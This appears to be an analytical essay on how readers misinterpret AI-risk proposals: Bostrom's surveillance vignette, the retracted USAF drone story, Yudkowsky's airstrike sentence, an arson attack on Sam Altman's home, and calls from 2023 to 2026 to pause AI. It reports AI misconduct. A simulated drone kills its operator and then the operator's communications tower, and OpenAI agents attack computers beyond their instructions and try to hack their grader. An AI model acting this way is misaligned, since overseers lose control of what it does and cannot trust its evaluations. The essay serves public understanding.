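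The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticised "Bostrom's plan" as a supposed "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter objected that Bostrom goes on to discuss the dangers of surveillance and global governance. The essayist admitted to being "a little sloppy", but pointed out that the essay elsewhere describes the argument as "pro-tanto" and not "all things considered". The same reply still referred to "the panopticon proposal".

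Everyone in these examples seems to have understood that the tag was imaginary. The words "vignette" and "thought experiment" show that the author has made something up, but not whether he favours it. Proposals also describe things that don't exist yet, as architects' drawings and party manifestos do. A reader has to follow the argument around the tag to find out whether Bostrom wants it.

### A case for surveillance or a reductio

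The argument that readers attribute to Bostrom has three premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will eventually let individuals devastate civilization.
2. Only near-total surveillance could reliably stop them.
3. Preventing devastation is worth near-total surveillance.

Anyone who accepts all three premises and expects technology to keep developing has a case for the tag. A reader who finds the tag intolerable can instead conclude that at least one of the premises must be wrong.

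But the tag being intolerable counts directly only against the third premise, which is a value judgement. The other two are factual, and they could be true even if their consequences were dreadful, so a critic needs separate evidence to reject them. The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* takes this approach, arguing that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it isn't clear that we must assume continuing technological development. It also reports Bostrom's condition accurately, saying that he wants people to consider surveillance to the extent that the hypothesis is true.

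How likely the hypothesis is also makes a difference. Let *p* be the probability that devastation happens without the tags, *D* how bad it would be, and *C* how bad life under the tags would be. If the tags would certainly prevent devastation and nothing milder would, they are worth having when

$$p\,D > C$$

A reader who thinks life under the tags would be a twentieth as bad as devastation should accept them once *p* is above 5%. A reader who expects the tags to lead to a permanent dictatorship, and thinks this at least as bad as devastation, should never accept them. These two readers could agree with every sentence in the paper and still disagree about whether it makes a case for surveillance or a reductio.

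Bostrom himself probably didn't mean a reductio, since that would require him to reject the conclusion, and there is good evidence in the paper that he doesn't. He writes that even people who are highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably favour much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent occasional region-wide destruction. He calls the protection it offers "a considerable reason" in its favour. In an endnote, he explains the device's sinister name as a reminder of possible abuse, so the name is weak evidence of a reductio, even though nobody trying to sell the device would choose it. The best reading is that Bostrom accepts the link between the hypothesis and the need for surveillance, but leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the benefits of surveillance would outweigh its drawbacks.

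### The drone that "killed the operator"

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) described his talk near the end of *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long article for the Society's website. They headed the section "AI – is Skynet here already?" Skynet is the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

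They wrote that in "one simulated test" a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, with a human operator making the final decision to attack. They quoted Hamilton: "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." He said the system scored points by destroying missile sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. "So what did it do?" he continued. "It killed the operator." Hamilton said that the trainers then taught the system that it would lose points for killing the operator, and that it responded by destroying the communication tower the operator used to send the order to stop.

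The story illustrates a real difficulty with reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out actions and learns to repeat those that score well. If the score counts only destroyed missile sites, the system loses points when an operator forbids an attack and can regain them by removing the operator. If killing the operator is penalized, the system can still destroy the tower that relays the operator's orders. Hamilton told the story to argue that nobody should discuss AI and autonomy without also discussing ethics.

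Nothing in the words Robinson and Bridgewater quoted suggests that the story is hypothetical. Hamilton used the past tense and said "we". He described a problem, an attempt to fix it and a new problem, which is how engineers often talk about tests they have run. Running such tests was also part of his job. Robinson and Bridgewater did call the example "seemingly plucked from a science fiction thriller", but people also say that about strange events that really happened. The next presentation in their article was by another US Air Force officer, Matthew Brown, who had been working on a series called "Stories from the Future", and they described his stories as fiction. A reader could reasonably infer that they would have called Hamilton's story fiction too if he had invented it.

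Readers who believed that the Air Force had run this simulation were therefore wrong about what had happened but had understood the text correctly. Some versions that spread online could mislead readers further. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes a tweet, shared hundreds of times, which said that the Air Force had trained a drone to destroy missile sites and that the AI "then started attacking the human operators". The word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot, so someone who read only the tweet's text might have thought that the drone had attacked real people.

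The story was spreading quickly by the beginning of June. Willison (2023) quoted it on his blog on 1 June. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* reported that the drone had decided it would be more efficient to remove its operator than to wait for approval, and called this a "test". DP Tribune's *US military AI drone simulation kills operator* also presented the simulation as real.

### The denial and the correction

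The Air Force denied the story at once. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told Full Fact that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". On 2 June the Royal Aeronautical Society added a notice to its article saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. Hamilton also said, "We've never run that experiment", and that the Air Force would not need to "in order to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

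The two explanations do not quite agree. Stefanek said Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context" and were meant to be "anecdotal". But the article quoted Hamilton at length, and the surrounding sentences made the test sound more real. Hamilton's own explanation, that he had used the wrong words, fits the quotations better. It is also less flattering to him, which makes it somewhat more credible.

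Both he and the Air Force still had an obvious interest in saying the test never happened. Full Fact could not verify which simulations the Air Force and its partners had run, and had no details about where outside the military the thought experiment came from. It concluded that there was no evidence for the original story now that its source had withdrawn it.

Experts had doubted the story before the correction. Paul Scharre, who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, told DefenseScoop in *What the Pentagon can learn* that his first reaction was to ask what had actually happened. In his experience, reinforcement learning systems surprise their makers by taking instructions literally or finding loopholes in the scoring, and rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the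 last brick fell, so it never lost. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, guessed that Hamilton was describing a discussion around a table.

The story's details give another reason for doubt. A simulated drone can kill its operator only if somebody has put the operator into the simulation as something the drone can attack, and has programmed the orders to stop when the operator dies. Somebody would have to do the same for the tower. Researchers could build such a simulation to study the problem, but they are unlikely to build one by accident. Most readers had no reason to know this, and many had just spent months hearing that AI might become dangerous. Scharre thought that a year earlier the story might have interested only a few specialists.

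Hamilton could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a few words to his London talk, such as "imagine that we were training a drone", because his readers were wrong only about whether the test had happened. Bostrom could not have prevented his as easily with a single phrase. Writing "I do not recommend this" beside the vignette would have been too strong, because he thinks the system might be worth building in some circumstances.

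### Whether the corrections reached people

The correction to the drone story reached some of the people who had passed it on. Willison added an update to his post saying that the story had turned out to be a thought experiment. On the forum The Motte, the person who had started the thread *AI and the military* left it up after another member disputed the story, so that more people would see the rebuttal.

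Other copies changed only partly or not at all. Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* includes the Society's correction at length, but its title still states the killing as fact. A page from UNDEF, Argentina's national defence university, says nobody was hurt because it was only a simulation, then calls the same story a hypothetical example. A copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's article on Readwise, a service for saving and annotating texts, still has the original wording because saved copies don't change when the publisher corrects the original.

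Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, examined a video in which the YouTuber Philip DeFranco told the story as fact. It appeared on Instagram on 2 June, the same day as the Society's correction. Tuquero could not establish when DeFranco recorded it, so he may not have had a chance to see the correction. She rated the claim false on 5 June, after the video had been online all weekend.

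These examples show that some people saw the correction, but not how much of the original audience did. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that several retractions had come out very quickly and had helped, but that "the damage was done". This was his impression and he had no figures.

He also thought the retraction made no difference to people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, because they told themselves that the incident could have happened. He himself did not think it could have happened the way Hamilton described. But Hamilton's correction withdrew only the claim that the test took place, and called the outcome plausible. Someone who read the whole correction could still believe, on the word of a US Air Force colonel, that an AI drone might one day kill its operator.

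## Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence and the charge that it calls for violence

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who had been warning about advanced AI for more than twenty years. An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and Yudkowsky thought it asked for too little. He expected that, under present conditions, building an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone on Earth. One sentence in his list of remedies mentions an airstrike on a data centre. Unlike Bostrom, who left open whether he wanted his surveillance system, Yudkowsky clearly wanted the policy he described. People have since argued mostly about what that policy was.

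### The passage clause by clause

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, which produce the most powerful AI models. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the specialised chips used for this), cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap over time. They would also track every GPU sold and make international agreements so that the work did not simply move abroad. The airstrike sentence is about a country that stays out of those agreements, and the paragraph after it is about the danger of nuclear war.

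| Question | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Who should act? | Governments, though he names no subject |
| Under what condition? | "If intelligence says that a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster" |
| What should they be ready to accept? | They should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium |
| By what means? | "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" |
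| What about nuclear war? | Preventing extinction by AI comes before preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and nuclear-armed allies should "run some risk" of one to prevent large training runs |

Yudkowsky wrote the whole list as instructions without saying who should carry them out. It can be inferred that he meant states, because only states sign treaties, receive intelligence reports and have air forces. The airstrike sentence also applies only if an agreement exists and a country outside it is building a cluster. No such agreement existed in March 2023, so he was not asking anyone to attack anything at the time.

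With "be willing to," Yudkowsky asks governments to be ready to strike. Other countries may never build the cluster if they believe those governments are ready, but they will believe it only if the governments would really attack. The phrase therefore softens the proposal less than it seems to.

Yudkowsky did not say how large the cluster would be, although the surrounding sentences are about large ones, and he did not mention any warning or negotiation before the strike. The country in his example has not signed the agreement. Most treaties bind only the states that join them, so his proposal goes further than punishing a member for breaking one.

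### Why it is a literal proposal

This is a conditional proposal, and Yudkowsky meant all of it literally, including the airstrike. He introduced his list with the words "Here's what would actually need to be done". The day after publication, he wrote on Twitter that politics rests on force, and that anyone who advocates an effective treaty should be honest that it may lead to war or to sanctions that starve families.

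Yudkowsky's later account of what he meant is more credible than most such accounts because he defended the airstrike sentence, the part that had caused the outrage. If he had been exaggerating, he could have escaped much of the criticism by saying so.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to take his advice, and on 31 March he wrote that he expected everyone to die. His pessimism doesn't make the proposal a figure of speech, since people often propose things they expect to be voted down. The proposal was not a trial balloon either, because he had committed himself to it before anyone reacted.

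### What readers took it to mean

Futurism reported that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary", though it then quoted his condition about a country outside the agreement. Its headline, preserved in Lifeboat Foundation's *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers*, includes no condition. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics used his own words for its headline, *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*. Someone who read only that headline would not know what makes a data centre "rogue", but could see that he didn't mean all data centres.

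Yudkowsky later called "bombing datacenters" a fabricated quotation and a lie. He is right about anyone who presents those words as a direct quotation. But "bombing" is a fair paraphrase of "airstrike", and the headline misleads mainly because it omits the agreement and the country that defies it.

The text gives less support to the nuclear reading. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that would not stop their research. He replied on 31 March that he had meant a conventional strike, which the allies should carry out even if the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. The wording supports him, because a government that planned to fire nuclear weapons first would hardly call this running "some risk" of an exchange. Vice's headline is closer to the text than its report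 of a threat, because Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war.

He also claimed that his meaning would be obvious to any reader who had not already been misled, which is doubtful. Another commentator noticed that some people seemed to have reached the nuclear reading on their own, probably after reading quickly. Yudkowsky's paragraph mentions a nuclear exchange twice without specifying who would start it. He knew which side he meant and, like the senders in the e-mail experiments, may have overestimated how clear he had made it.

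An earlier remark may have added to the confusion. Speaking off the cuff before he wrote the TIME article, Yudkowsky wondered how a ban could hold against North Korea or another rogue state, and imagined a future in which the United States and China had signed a treaty committing both to use nuclear weapons to enforce it. He later wrote that he had forgotten saying this and did not endorse it as a policy, and he apologised for the example. The TIME article does not discuss nuclear enforcement.

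Other critics said that the article called for violence. In one sense it did, since airstrikes kill people. The charge is false if it means that Yudkowsky wanted individuals to attack AI companies, because nothing in the article suggests that. He answered that in ordinary speech "violence" usually means unlawful force. People who support taxes don't usually say they endorse violence, even though the state will use force against those who refuse to pay. In a 2026 essay he added that people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its force, but they can't predict an attack by a stranger.

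Yudkowsky's distinction works well for domestic law, but a strike on a country that never accepted the treaty is a harder case. The government there might have had plenty of warning even though the technicians in the building had no warning and no say in the decision. A critic can reasonably call this violence, as long as they also tell readers that it means military action by states.

In the article itself, Yudkowsky ruled out reading the whole passage as hyperbole. Hyperbole normally conveys a milder claim than its literal words, but he rejected the milder claim, writing that he did not mean that everyone would die "as in 'maybe possibly some remote chance'" but as "the obvious thing that would happen". A reader who finds extinction by AI absurd may prefer to think he was exaggerating, which is charitable but mistaken about what he believed.

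### Critics who understood it

Some critics understood the proposal correctly and thought it was terrible. Vice was wrong about the nuclear threat, but it also argued that an airstrike by the United States or China on the other's data centres would certainly start a war. It said it was hard to imagine the United States holding back any military strength if China bombed a data centre in San Antonio. This example assumes that one of the two countries has stayed outside the agreement, but Yudkowsky's article makes no exception for great powers, and he used Russia as an example in his clarification.

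Yudkowsky conceded that attacking a country outside the treaty would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. Israel also destroyed a suspected nuclear facility in Syria in 2007, and neither attack led to a full-scale war. But Iraq and Syria had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are a poor guide to what would follow a strike on Russia.

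How dangerous the data centre is makes most of the difference. Suppose that, if left alone, it would kill everyone with probability *q*. Suppose also that a strike would remove this danger but start a nuclear war with probability *r*, and that the war would kill a share *k* of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, the strike lowers the expected number of deaths if

$$r\,k < q$$

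If the chance of war is 20% and the war would kill half of humanity, the strike saves lives on average only when *q* is above 10%. Refusing to strike looks reckless to someone who puts *q* at 90%, while someone who puts it at 1% would expect the strike to be ten times as deadly as the data centre. The formula leaves out the chance that the intelligence is wrong, that the strike fails, or that negotiation would have worked, all of which weaken the case for attacking. It also leaves out future generations, who would never exist after an extinction but might after a nuclear war, which strengthens the case. Several readers who rejected the proposal accepted that it made sense given Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger, but said their own estimate was much lower.

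### From the article to a draft treaty

From 2025, MIRI developed the idea in proposals for an international treaty. According to the summary in Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, the draft would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. In this respect it is milder than the TIME article, which called on governments to shut down the large clusters.

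Yudkowsky also described enforcement in more detail, using an example in which North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. Diplomats first tell its government that the United States and China are frightened and will destroy the building with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. The strike follows only if diplomacy fails. He thinks North Korea would probably not respond with a nuclear attack, but he would accept that risk. The 2023 sentence omits both the warning and the explicit limit to conventional weapons, and including either would have prevented some of the misreadings.

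Yudkowsky defends such blunt language by arguing that wars often start because one government fails to predict what another will fight over. His examples are Germany's invasion of Poland in 1939 and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. On this view, a treaty that was vague about the use of force would make an airstrike more likely.

A 2025 list of AI policy research questions by MIRI's researchers includes conflict between great powers over AI among the catastrophes to avoid. Critics expect enforcing a ban to cause such a conflict. Some also say that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky replies that people in the 1940s and 1950s said the same about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that governments then slowed it without a tyranny. But as readers of his essay pointed out, governments did this after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and may not agree to anything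 similar for AI until after a disaster.

### "If you really believed this, you would use violence"

Some opponents of AI regulation use Yudkowsky's prediction against him. If he really thought that AI was about to kill everyone, they argue, he would support violence against the people building it. Written out, the argument is a reductio:

1. Yudkowsky and others say they believe that AI will kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
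2. Attacks on AI companies and their staff would help to stop it.
3. Anyone who believes that everyone will otherwise die should support attacks that would help to prevent it.
4. So if they really believed it, they would support such attacks.
5. They condemn such attacks.
6. So they do not really believe it.

In a variant of this argument, the critic says that supporting such attacks is unacceptable, so the belief that AI is dangerous must be false. This doesn't follow, because whether AI is dangerous doesn't depend on what people might do if they believed it. If a man terrified of a coming nuclear war had murdered the owner of a uranium mine in 1945, his crime would not have been evidence that he was wrong to expect one.

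The version about sincerity needs a fuller answer. Premise 2 is a claim about what would work, but people act on what they think would work, so a critic who calls Yudkowsky insincere has to show that he believes premise 2. He has argued against it at length. He points out that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close the company's AI research, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought, and if one country banned the work, researchers could carry on in another. Closing one coal-fired power station slightly reduces global warming, but on his account closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only a little later.

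One objection is that a delay might help, especially if governments used the time to agree on a treaty. Another is that an attacker may hope to frighten other executives into stopping, whereas Yudkowsky's argument assumes that the replacements would carry on undeterred. These objections weaken the claim that violence could never have any useful effect, but they don't show that its benefits would outweigh the harm to the victims and to the prospects for a treaty.

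Yudkowsky also argues that violent movements lose public sympathy, and the evidence on this is mixed. In 2021, Orazani and colleagues combined the results of experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Reading about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a modest effect. Violent protest lowered support by 0.04 of a standard deviation, too little to distinguish from no effect. Violence therefore seems mainly to prevent a movement from gaining support, with no clear loss of the support it already has. These experiments also cannot measure whether violence achieves anything through intimidation.

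The argument that attacks would fail has the awkward implication that they would be fine if they succeeded. When people put this to Yudkowsky, he denied it and referred them to an essay arguing that, among humans, ends do not justify means. This reply to premise 3 doesn't depend on any forecast about AI companies. If a surgeon refuses to kill a healthy visitor whose organs would save five dying patients, nobody concludes that she secretly thinks the five will recover. Similarly, a person can believe that everyone is in danger and still refuse to commit murder.

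Yudkowsky also argues that a legal ban on superintelligence would only work if it applied everywhere, and that states can try to impose such a ban but a man with a petrol bomb can't. He can therefore support an airstrike under a treaty and oppose an attack on an executive's house without contradicting himself. One reader of his essay agreed that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but objected that governments often use force capriciously too. Another asked what people should do if the authorities refuse to act. Yudkowsky's argument against private attacks still applies in that case, because an attack would not create the missing law.

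The reductio therefore doesn't show that he is insincere. Making it in public can also be dangerous, because a listener who already expects extinction and finds violence tolerable may take it as advice. Yudkowsky accuses some supporters of faster AI development of taunting activists in this way because they expect violence to discredit the movement.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleged under oath that it was Daniel Moreno-Gama, who had travelled there from Texas. According to her statement, the bomb set fire to the top of a driveway gate at about 3:37 a.m. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down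 and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. Nobody was hurt.

The document had three parts. In one, its author called on others to commit crimes, listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors, and said he had killed or tried to kill Altman. Another discussed "our impending extinction". The last was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

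Moreno-Gama, who is 20, faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property with explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the prosecutor Craig Missakian said that his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. This statement was also conditional, and leaving out the "if" would have turned it into an accusation. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that California charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder.

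The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home denied the state charges at a hearing in May, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and the judge granted her request for an evaluation. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), she called the case "a property crime at best". On 8 July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

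### Whether rhetoric contributed

The complaint is good evidence that Moreno-Gama feared extinction by AI, assuming he wrote the document. The complaint doesn't describe what he had read or heard, or mention Yudkowsky or the TIME article. Villalobos included only the facts she needed to justify an arrest, so investigators may know more. Ward said that Moreno-Gama had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI, which suggests that he followed the debate but doesn't show which writers influenced him. The headline of Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called him an "AI doomer". That label describes his opinion of AI and isn't evidence that a particular author inspired him.

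In one line of the document, its author treated violence as a test of whether someone means what he says, much like the critics who accuse Yudkowsky of insincerity. He wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". Nothing in the complaint shows that he had come across the critics' reductio, and he could easily have had the idea himself.

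People began arguing about the causes within hours. Altman suggested that a critical New Yorker profile of him, published earlier that week, may have played a role, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). An FBI official called the attack planned, but the complaint does not establish when the planning began, so it neither supports nor rules out Altman's suggestion.

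Altman also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* condemned the attack but argued that this request was hollow, because Altman and other AI executives had themselves spent years warning that AI might end humanity, and the public had started to believe them. It also noted that OpenAI had fought attempts to regulate it, and argued that people who can restrain AI companies through votes and laws are much less likely to turn to violence. This is plausible, but the column offers no evidence that it applies to Moreno-Gama.

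Yudkowsky condemned the attack and wrote that he did not want Altman to have to fear "fire in the night". He accepted that leaders of a movement have a duty to ask their followers to be peaceful, but he thought mental illness was too common for anyone to expect them to succeed every time. He also thought society should not limit what everyone else may say about a danger to humanity because of how one disturbed person might react.

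His argument is about whether people should keep giving warnings, and it would hold even if warnings sometimes contribute to violence. They probably do make violence somewhat more likely. If millions of people hear that a few companies are about to kill everyone, it would not be surprising if one of them attacked a company. Showing that a particular warning contributed to this attack would require evidence that Moreno-Gama had encountered it and that it affected what he did, and the complaint contains no such evidence.

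How others report a warning may matter as well. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that describing his call for a treaty as a call for violence might "even encourage actual terrorism". He had no evidence for this either, but the concern is reasonable. Someone who has heard only that he called for bombing data centres, and not that governments would do it to a country that defied a treaty, could more easily think that it is something for an individual to do.

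## Calls to pause or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

The open letter that Yudkowsky thought too weak came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Yudkowsky could explain what he meant in his article, but nobody could speak for all the signatories, and those who explained themselves gave different reasons. Similar disputes followed in 2026, when the staff and executives of AI companies began to call for slower development.

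### The letter of March 2023

The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which was then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to begin immediately, last at least six months, include all the key companies and be verifiable. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and outside experts would write shared safety rules. Other work on AI could continue.

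Most of the letter's proposal is specific enough to be taken literally. The weakest part is the threshold, because the letter contains no measure of how powerful a system is. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so a rival could not easily have known whether its own next model would exceed the threshold. The signatories also did not name a government or explain how anyone would check compliance.

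### What signing meant

Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, approached roughly the first hundred signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause and asked why they had signed (*Why They're Worried*, 2023). Many of those they interviewed did not believe the pause would happen, or thought it would make little difference. Relatively few worried mainly about human extinction. More feared that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to release products that would spread disinformation, give biased advice or make a few companies even more powerful. Some hoped the letter would alert the public and push regulators to act.

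The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed. Struckman and Kupiec let their interviewees approve the passages about them. This protects against misquotation, but it also gave people who had seen the letter attacked a chance to sound more moderate. The signatories who replied may differ from those who didn't, so the interviews are good evidence that intentions varied but poor evidence of how many signatories had each one.

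People can want a pause while doubting that it will happen. Yudkowsky literally proposed a worldwide ban, though he did not expect one. A signatory who wanted the six-month pause but expected companies to ignore the letter was also making a literal proposal. Someone who thought the six-month pause pointless and signed to get legislators' attention was closer to hyperbole, because they used an extreme demand to make a milder point. But readers could not tell from the letter that some signatories did not want the pause.

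A signature on the letter is good evidence that the signatory was worried enough about the speed of AI development to be associated with its demand. To learn more about a signatory's views, readers need something that person wrote or said separately. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, signed the letter and told Reuters that it wasn't perfect but that its spirit was right.

### Two later statements

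In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The ban would stay in place until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

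The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have stopped training that companies were already planning, whereas the statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which did not exist. The ban sounds more extreme and might well be permanent, but a signatory who thought superintelligence was decades away could support it without wanting anyone to stop work that year. Another who thought the next large model might become superintelligent would have to oppose training it. The statement did not say which training runs counted as developing superintelligence, or who would enforce the ban.

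On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the employees asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". They wanted the government to support an international effort to make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems do themselves.

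The employees asked for a way to slow AI development, without saying that anyone should use it yet. A CNN story, republished by 6abc as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), reported that they had urged the government to slow development. The story left out the condition, as had some headlines about Yudkowsky's airstrike remark. The mistake is easier to understand here, because people who ask for a way to slow development usually expect to need it, and some signatories may well have wanted an immediate slowdown.

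The list of signatories is little help in interpreting the letter. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. It has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Only 70 left a public comment, so for about 94% of signatories, readers had only the shared text. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had both endorsed the letter. They gave up little by doing so, since the letter was addressed to the government and did not require either company to stop anything.

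### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the employees' phrase to make a stronger demand. He wrote in September that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, starting now.

He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two developments had since changed his mind. AI was helping to build its successors, and he said this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. And in July, OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computers they had no instructions to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had tried to hack the software that was grading them.

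Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objected that he did not explain how he reached this forecast. Because he wrote "could" and gave no probability, a year without such a botnet would not show that he was wrong.

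His plan had three steps:

- Embedded evaluators: every leading AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei cited bank supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent.
- Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
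- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded outside evaluators. The essay's main demand, slower progress, was conditional on agreements with other companies or on regulation.

Amodei wrote that pacing means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He added that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that one provision would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, if the new model advances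 its capabilities.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from a pause. Suppose a company used to need 12 months to develop each new model, and help from AI has cut this to six. Human researchers and older models could keep working during a 90-day wait, so the wait would raise development time to nine months at most, which is still less than the original 12.

| Statement | What should happen | When | Who should act |
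|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At once, for at least six months | AI companies, or governments if they refuse |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it can be safe and the public supports it | Not stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Build the means to slow automated AI research | Build them now, use them if necessary | The US government, through an international effort |
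| Amodei's first essay, September 2026 | Slower improvement, checked by outsiders | Now, with no end date | Companies first, then governments |

Amodei's view of a pause that everyone joins is less clear. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reported that the September essay lists four levels of possible agreement with China, the highest being a full pause. In November he gave three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. A pause that included China would address only the first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asked him to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties took part. The most likely reading is that he would reserve a full pause for an emergency, since he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if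 it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### Agreement on the word "pace"

Other executives endorsed the September essay within two days. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, and promised to admit embedded evaluators as well. xAI's Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

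Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This is a different policy from slowing development, because Amodei was worried about models that companies use internally to build better models, and withholding those from customers would not slow that process. As with the 2023 letter, people had publicly backed the same words but meant different things, though this time one of them explained the difference within days.

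President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump also called the fear of AI a "hoax", The New Indian Express reported, so he did not accept the warning behind the essay. But he and the *Global Times* both treated the slowdown as something Amodei really wanted.

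### Motives and meaning

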